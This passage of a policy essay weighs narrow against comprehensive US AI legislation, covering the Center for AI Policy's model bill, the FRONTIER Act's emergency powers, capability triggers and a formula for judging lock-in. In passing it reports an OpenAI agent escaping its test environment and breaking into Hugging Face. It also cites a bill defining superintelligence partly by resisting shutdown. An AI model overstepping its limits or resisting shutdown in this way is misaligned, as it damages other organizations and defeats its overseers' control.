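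Most of the law also lasted. Its clearest example of a long-wanted power was the authority to search a home and tell the owner later. In July 2003 the House voted 309 to 118 to cut off money for such searches, but the cutoff never became law. In 2006 Congress kept the power but limited how long notice could be delayed and required yearly statistics.

Congress narrowed the business records power in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection of phone records. That power lapsed in March 2020, along with roving wiretaps in intelligence cases, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. Trump, angry about surveillance of a former campaign adviser, had threatened a veto. Secret use of the law and a later president's grievance thus weakened it more than its origins did.

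This should reassure AI advocates only a little. The act's sponsors were a president, his Justice Department and the chairs of congressional committees, who had authority whether or not critics trusted their motives, but a small nonprofit has little besides its reputation. The sponsors also had an enemy that almost all Americans wanted to fight, whereas after an AI incident Congress might have to confront some of the country's most valuable companies.

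### How to answer the accusations

Publishing a bill before a crisis gives critics time to read it. It also lets them prove that the proposal predates the crisis, but this hurts the sponsors' credibility less if they never hid the bill. The Center for AI Policy published its model bill early, so critics could not fairly have called it a secret plan if a disaster had followed.

Advocates accused of hoping for harm can best respond by asking Congress to pass the bill now, because if they succeeded they would no longer need a disaster. This response works only if they actually want the bill passed now. An opponent could cast doubt on that by quoting Green-Lowe's statement that his group had no particular year in mind for its bill. Lieu is less open to this criticism because he wanted his kill switch bill passed within the year.

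An advocate can also say in advance which events would support the bill and which would not. Elmore warns that people mistake specific scenarios for predictions, so describing an event's relevant features would work better than telling a story. The description might cover any case in which an AI agent exceeds the limits its developer set and damages another organization's systems. Listing the events that would not count matters more for credibility. If a criminal used a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, an advocate of shutdown powers could say publicly that the case had no bearing on her bill. She would give up some publicity, but people would have more reason to believe her the next time.

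The remedy also has to fit the incident. The Heritage Foundation's *The Myth That Climate Change Created Harvey, Irma* accused politicians of exploiting the two hurricanes to promote climate policies that would not prevent such disasters. Advocates can answer that emissions limits are meant to work over the long term, but it is fair to ask whether any bill would prevent the kind of incident used to promote it. Lieu would have trouble answering that question about his kill switch bill because of its exception for structured tests.

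A comprehensive frontier bill will always contain parts that have nothing to do with the latest incident, and advocates can say which parts those are. After the Hugging Face break-in, they could have argued that an outside audit might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment. But OpenAI admitted responsibility within five days, so they could not honestly have claimed that a fifteen-day reporting deadline would have brought the news out sooner. Tests for biological weapons risk would have been irrelevant to the break-in. The deadline and the tests may still be worth passing, but advocates have to justify them with other evidence.

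### The accusation of serving the laboratories

Advocates who back weak bills now also have a credibility problem, because critics can say that they serve the companies they claim to restrain. Brennan and colleagues make a version of this argument in their attack on weak regulation. Critics can also cite Sam Altman, who suggested to the Senate in 2023 that an agency license the most capable models, but told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

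Opponents of regulation make almost the opposite accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies. That is a good answer to Sacks, but it doesn't address Brennan and colleagues' concern that large companies prefer light rules to heavy ones.

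A single appeal can draw several of these accusations at once. After Anthropic's November 2025 report on the Claude spying campaign, Senator Chris Murphy posted that Congress had to make AI regulation a priority immediately. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" and called the studies behind the alarm dubious. Meta released its own models for anyone to download, so LeCun's employer also had a stake.

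Funding makes the suspicion harder to dispel. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, in its legal fight with Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that Musk did not fund the group. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that Brad Carson helps lead. Carson later attacked the June draft's limits on state law, but a critic who knew only about the donation could reasonably wonder whose interests he was serving.

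Advocates can answer this accusation better through their actions than by insisting on their good faith. They can disclose who pays them, say publicly what a weak bill leaves out, and refuse to support it if it would block stricter state laws. They could also avoid the accusation by rejecting every weak bill, but if one of those bills might have prevented an accident, their opponents would have their best evidence that the advocates were hoping for one.

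## Can advocates do both, and how should they judge a particular bill?

Advocates can keep a comprehensive bill ready and still support the better narrow bills that come along. The two efforts can conflict if they compete for limited staff time, money, legislators' attention or bargaining leverage.

A small team can write a bill in several months and then update it with less work. Campaigning for a bill takes far more work, but endorsing one takes very little. Green-Lowe recalls that the Center for AI Policy was the only group listed as endorsing a 2024 bill on synthetic DNA. The bill would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories to check who was ordering DNA from them, to prevent terrorists from getting AI-designed weapons by mail.

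Aides' attention is harder to share. The Center's staff met most of the congressional aides responsible for AI about once a quarter, for half an hour. If they used most of that time on a reporting bill, they had little left to discuss an agency with the power to block a release. Still, whichever bill they discuss, the aide needs to understand why a developer might lose control of a model.

Donors can see whether a narrow law has passed, but they have much more trouble judging a group that prepares for a crisis, because its work may show no result for years.

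The two strategies conflict most directly over leverage. Sponsors have no reason to improve a bill for an advocate who will endorse it anyway, so she may do better to withhold her support while they are still writing it. This works only if they need her support. Once the text is final, she can no longer bargain for changes and has to decide whether the bill is worth passing.

### The Center for AI Policy

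The Center for AI Policy pursued both courses with about six people on average. Four volunteers with no political experience started it in June 2023, and most of them left soon after it hired its first professionals that winter. It did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025.

On April 9, 2024, the Center for AI Policy published its model bill. According to the Center's *Release* (2024), the bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with permits for advanced systems, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted a Politico Pro report that the bill had no sponsors in Congress. A critic in Reason magazine wrote that the emergency powers would last six months. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*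 that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

The 2025 revision relied mainly on mandatory private audits. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a model's deployment if it found the model's audit inadequate. Companies that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips wholesale in a quarter would have to report the sales, and groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue. Green-Lowe later estimated the cost at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion a year for the industry.

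The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the revised bill as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. The group also offers to help any office that wants to compromise or use only a small part of the bill, with or without credit. For offices that found even that too ambitious, it had three "bite-sized" proposals, one of which was whistleblower protection. Its *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* notes that federal law has dedicated protections for people who report problems in meat safety, aviation and securities, but none for employees of AI companies.

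The Center for AI Policy explained its timing differently to different audiences. Its paper *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (2025) argued to the new Congress that every day without a comprehensive law allowed companies to deploy systems without adequate testing. But Green-Lowe later wrote that the strategy had been "primarily to get the legislation ready" and make it familiar in Congress before a crisis came. He added that the group had also asked Congress to pass the bill immediately, though he hadn't thought its chances were good. The two statements are compatible, because lobbyists often ask for laws they don't expect to get soon.

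Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings between the group and congressional offices in under two years. Three offices accepted changes to their AI bills, of the kind that would give a safety office more power or protect its officials' funding. He followed Washington custom and did not name the offices, so outsiders cannot check how much the changes mattered. None of the three bills passed. In the group's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus lists eight other bipartisan bills that the group had endorsed and Congress had not passed.

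Green-Lowe limited the time his staff spent on moderate bills. He expected Congress to pass them once it returned to AI, and he thought other groups, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, were better placed to help. Few groups were willing to ask openly for binding federal rules, so he wanted his group to concentrate on doing so. This is a sensible division of labor. Advocates can together pursue both approaches even if each organization specializes, as long as those working on the comprehensive bill don't attack the narrow ones.

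In 2025 Green-Lowe announced that the group would close unless it raised enough money within 30 days. It did not, and Kraus's newsletter reported that the group was essentially shutting down. Former staff also blamed hurried hiring, disagreements about direction and donors who preferred research to lobbying.

The group therefore closed about a year before OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. Its model bill was still available, but the group no longer had staff to promote it in Congress when members were looking for ideas. Like the model bill, the FRONTIER Act combines outside audits, a federal office and emergency orders. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, because several of these ideas were circulating before the group took them up.

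Its failure is weak evidence against doing both, because a group that only prepared for a crisis would have had the same trouble raising money and even less to show its donors. The more practical lesson is that a pre-drafted bill needs funding for people to promote it until a crisis comes. A group that can't count on that funding could try to leave its work with people who will still be there, such as committee staff or a member with a safe seat.

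### Splitting a package

Advocates can also combine the two courses by writing a comprehensive package that Congress can pass in pieces. The Great American AI Act began as a single draft that might have gone to eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its sponsors divided it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. (The article seems inconsistent about whether the FRONTIER Act is one of the 11.) Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a floor vote in December.

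Splitting a bill lets each part move as fast as its committee allows. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the safety provisions became a formal bill within seven weeks of the draft's release, which is fast for Congress. The Center for AI Policy had made a similar offer in 2024, when its *Model Legislation* invited offices to use "part or all" of the text.

Splitting a large package risks letting Congress pass the popular parts and abandon the rest. An unpopular requirement can pass as part of a package because members want something else in it. Once the sponsors had split the draft, a representative who wanted money for AI research no longer had to accept audits of frontier developers to get it. By the end of the summer, the House Science Committee had approved its share of the bills, while the FRONTIER Act, which was in another committee, had not yet had a hearing. None of the bills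 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Splitting a bill can also separate the two sides of a bargain. Suppose one bill barred states from regulating frontier models and another created the federal audits meant to replace state rules. Congress could pass the first and never pass the second. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by keeping both in one bill. If sponsors have to separate them, they can write the ban on state regulation so that it takes effect only after the federal audits have begun.

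Recombining narrow bills into one package brings back the difficulty of passing a comprehensive bill. A package of 11 approved bills has 11 sets of opponents, and a senator who objects to one part can hold up all of it. Recombining works best when the package can be attached to a must-pass bill and the leadership has already settled the disputed parts.

### Emergency powers held in reserve

A modest law can contain one strong power that officials use only in an emergency. For example, Congress could take the emergency power in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a more ambitious bill, and attach it to a law that otherwise required only incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains how the power would work.

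The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order after preliminarily determining that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow that. This order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in federal court in Washington. The penalty for violating an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the act's rules on audits and reports.

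Green-Lowe gives the best argument for settling emergency powers in advance. Without clear legal authority, officials might lose days working out what they were allowed to do, or they might panic and nationalize the whole industry over a marginal threat. He concedes that emergency powers are only for crises that last days or weeks. They are useless against a danger that develops within hours, and unnecessary if it develops slowly enough for Congress to pass an ordinary law.

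The power could fail because the legal standard is too high. The U.S. House text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The damage from the break-in at Hugging Face was far below those thresholds. To stop OpenAI from using the model, the Secretary would have had to show that something far worse was impending, and a judge might not have agreed.

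It could also fail because nobody warns the Secretary in time. The bill would require licensed verifiers to report an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, auditors of companies in the next tier down would certify only that a company had complied with its chosen safety framework, without judging whether the framework was good enough. If a smaller company built the dangerous model, the Secretary would depend heavily on that company's own reports.

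Even if the government received a warning, it would need engineers to assess the warning. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would carry it out. The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but none of the nine sections in the official summary provides that official with a budget or staff. By contrast, the June draft would have raised the federal testing center's budget to $100 million a year, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group.

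Finally, the Secretary might refuse to act, or might act for the wrong reasons. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the export controls that the Trump administration imposed on Anthropic in June "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to improvise a punishment and present it as an emergency measure, since the Secretary would have to publish reasons to Congress and defend them at a hearing. It would also leave no fallback if the Secretary did nothing.

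Advocates should therefore judge an emergency power by who would hold it and what that person would know. The power adds a good deal to a reporting law that pays for a competent staff and brings in a steady supply of incident reports. In a law that does neither, it may be worth very little, and sponsors may still use it to claim that the problem is solved.

### Duties that begin at a trigger

Congress could also enact a strict duty now but have it take effect only when AI systems reach a defined capability or cause a defined incident. Developers who say a danger is remote would have less reason to object, because by their own account they would not have to comply for years. If they were wrong, the duty would take effect without a new law.

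The computing thresholds in existing frontier laws are a simple trigger of this kind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that American bills often combine a high computing threshold with one for cost or revenue. Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates danger.

Triggers based on capability follow the danger more closely but are much harder to apply. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence by several abilities, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorization and continuing to run when someone tries to shut it down. If any one of these were enough, the ban might already cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but if all were required, a developer could spend years disputing whether its model had the last one while continuing to sell it.

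Someone also has to test whether a model has the ability that triggers new duties, and its developer has a reason not to look very hard. Requiring outside testing from the start would address this, but that duty would apply immediately, so developers will fight it now.

Incidents are easier to prove than abilities, but an incident trigger usually takes effect only after harm has occurred. The shutdown power in Lieu's kill switch bill, for example, is triggered by certain catastrophic incidents. Drafters could set a lower trigger for a lighter duty, such as requiring a developer to undergo an outside audit within 60 days if its agent escapes from a test, whether or not the escape hurts anyone.

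Congress can override a trigger once it starts to operate, as it did with a Medicare rule. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that cut doctors' fees automatically whenever spending grew faster than a target. After a cut took effect in 2002, doctors protested, and Congress overrode the formula 17 times before repealing it in 2015. Frontier developers would have similar reasons to seek a delay as their models approached a threshold, and by then they might be richer and more important to the military.

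The Voting Rights Act of 1965 had an effective trigger. Its strictest provisions applied at once to states and counties that had used a literacy test in November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents were registered or had voted in that year's presidential election. Federal officials could use official figures to determine which places were covered, and no court could review their determination. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down this formula because Congress was still relying on decades-old data.

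AI has no equivalent of turnout figures yet. A narrow reporting law could start to provide one, which is a reason to pass it before or alongside any duty that depends on a count of incidents.

### A rule for judging a bill

When a narrow bill's text is final, an advocate can decide whether to support it with four estimates:

- ***B*** is the benefit of the comprehensive law, compared with passing nothing.
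- ***b*** is the benefit of the narrow law, minus the value of any state protection it removes.
- ***q*** is the chance that the comprehensive law passes eventually if nothing passes now.
- ***r*** is the chance that it passes eventually if the narrow law passes now.

Lock-in makes *r* lower than *q*, but *r* may be higher if the narrow law builds useful institutions. The rule assumes that the comprehensive law would replace the narrow one, so the country ends up with *B* or *b* but never both.

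If Congress passes nothing now, the expected benefit is *qB*. If it passes the narrow law, there is a chance *r* of getting *B* later and a chance 1 − *r* of keeping *b*, for an expected benefit of *rB* + (1 − *r*)*b*. The narrow law is the better choice when that sum is greater than *qB*, which is the same as saying:

*b*(1 − *r*) > (*q* − *r*)*B*

The left side is the value of the narrow law in the cases where nothing replaces it. The right side is the cost of making the comprehensive law less likely. The two are equal when:

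*r* = (*qB* − *b*) / (*B* − *b*)

If *B* is 100, *b* is the narrow law's benefit as a percentage of the comprehensive law's. Suppose the narrow law provides a tenth of the benefit, so *b* = 10, and the comprehensive law has a 20 percent chance if Congress waits. The break-even chance of a comprehensive law after the narrow one passes is (20 − 10) / 90, or about 11 percent. Passing the narrow law could therefore cut the chance of a comprehensive one by more than two-fifths and still be worthwhile.

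Now suppose the chance of passing a comprehensive law after waiting is only 9 percent, about what the earlier illustration gave for a three-year wait with a single opportunity. Waiting is then worth 9 and the narrow law 10, so the narrow law is still the better choice even if it makes a comprehensive law impossible.

The result changes if the bill takes away more state protection than it adds. With *b* = −2 and *q* back at 20 percent, the break-even is 22 / 102, or about 21.6 percent, so the bill would be worth supporting only if it made a comprehensive law more likely. Bullock judged the June draft "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. That is a real example of a negative *b*, although the draft was much broader than a narrow measure.

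| Narrow law's net benefit (*b*) | Break-even *r* if *q* = 9% | Break-even *r* if *q* = 20% | Break-even *r* if *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10.8% | 21.6% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 18.4% | 49.0% |
| 10 | None: narrow law always ahead | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 25 | None: narrow law always ahead | None: narrow law always ahead | 33.3% |

As a shortcut, advocates should support a narrow law, however much lock-in it causes, if its benefit as a percentage of the comprehensive law's benefit is higher than the comprehensive law's percentage chance of passing. They should oppose it if its net benefit is negative, unless they have good reason to think it will lead to something better. Only bills between these two cases require a careful estimate of lock-in.

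The reporting bill described at the beginning had sponsors in both parties, but an advocate thought it far too weak. She might put its benefit at 5 and the chance of a comprehensive law at 10 percent. The break-even is then about 5 percent, so she should reject the bill only if it would at least halve the chance of a comprehensive law. A reporting duty that leaves states free to do more is unlikely to do that. If the sponsors add a permanent ceiling that voids state audits, she might lower *b* to −3. The break-even then rises to nearly 13 percent, so the bill would have to raise the chance of a comprehensive law to that level to be worth supporting. Her estimates are guesses, but she can usually tell whether *b* is positive by comparing the duties the bill creates with the state duties it would displace.

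### When the chance of passing matters

The rule doesn't include the narrow bill's own chance of passing. Suppose an advocate's support would raise that chance from 30 to 40 percent. The expected gain is 10 percent of the difference in value between passing the bill and not passing it. A larger or smaller effect on the vote would change the size of the gain, but not whether the bill is good or bad. If supporting the bill takes no resources, she only needs to know which outcome is better.

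Campaigning takes staff time, however. With *b* = 10, *q* = 20 percent and *r* = 15 percent, the expected benefit is 23.5 with the narrow law and 20 without it, a difference of 3.5. A campaign that raises the narrow law's chance of passing by ten percentage points therefore adds 0.35. If the same staff could raise the comprehensive law's chance by just one percentage point, they would add 0.9 with the narrow law in place or 1 without it. In that case, she should endorse the narrow bill and put her staff on the comprehensive one.

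She should do the opposite if the numbers are different. A narrow bill two votes short of passage may deserve a month of everyone's time, especially if the comprehensive bill has no sponsor and another month of work would hardly change that. The same calculation applies to opposing a bill. If a bill fails the rule by a small margin, fighting it probably isn't worth the effort, and she can decline to endorse it instead.

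### What the rule leaves out

Delay makes waiting less attractive than the formula suggests. The formula leaves out the good a narrow law does in the years before a comprehensive law replaces it. The comprehensive law may also arrive too late to prevent some of the harm. If delay halves the comprehensive law's value to 50, with *b* = 10 and *q* = 20 percent, the break-even falls from 11 percent to zero. Green-Lowe estimated in May 2025 that even a bill with massive support would not produce working regulations until about October 2027, because Congress has to pass it, an agency has to hire people and write rules, and companies need time to comply.

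More than one window may open, and lock-in may not last through all of them. Suppose a comprehensive law has a steady chance of passing, equivalent to the earlier rate of 0.06 a year, and the country has ten years to pass it. Its chance of passing is about 45 percent. If a narrow law blocks it completely for three years and has no effect afterward, the chance falls to about 34 percent. With *b* = 10, the break-even is 39 percent, so the narrow law is the worse choice. With *b* = 20, the break-even is about 31 percent, so the narrow law is better. Someone who expects many good opportunities can lose a lot even from temporary lock-in, which is one reason to look closely at a bill's end dates.

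The rule leaves out leverage because it takes the bill's text as given. An advocate who announces early that a bill passes her test may lose the chance to improve it. If holding out has a 30 percent chance of raising *b* from 2 to 10 and a 10 percent chance of killing the bill, she has to weigh the possible improvement against the possible loss. She should also ask who else would have to hold out with her. Once the text is final, she should accept it if it is better than passing nothing, even if she asked for more.

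The hardest disagreement is over *B*. Two people who agree on every political forecast could still give a congressional office opposite advice if they value the comprehensive law differently. Someone who believes it would greatly reduce the risk of human extinction might value it at 1,000 against a narrow law's 10. With *q* at 20 percent, her break-even is 19.2 percent, so she can tolerate almost no lock-in. Someone who thinks the comprehensive law is only twice as good as the narrow one should take the narrow law however much lock-in it causes.

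Other people think *B* is negative because they expect officials to misuse a power to halt AI development, or think such a power would give China the lead. For them lock-in is an advantage, and they may support a reporting law hoping Congress will stop there. So a narrow bill can attract both people who want it to lead to a stronger law and people who want it to prevent one. An advocate whose allies include a frontier developer should ask what the developer expects to happen to *r*.
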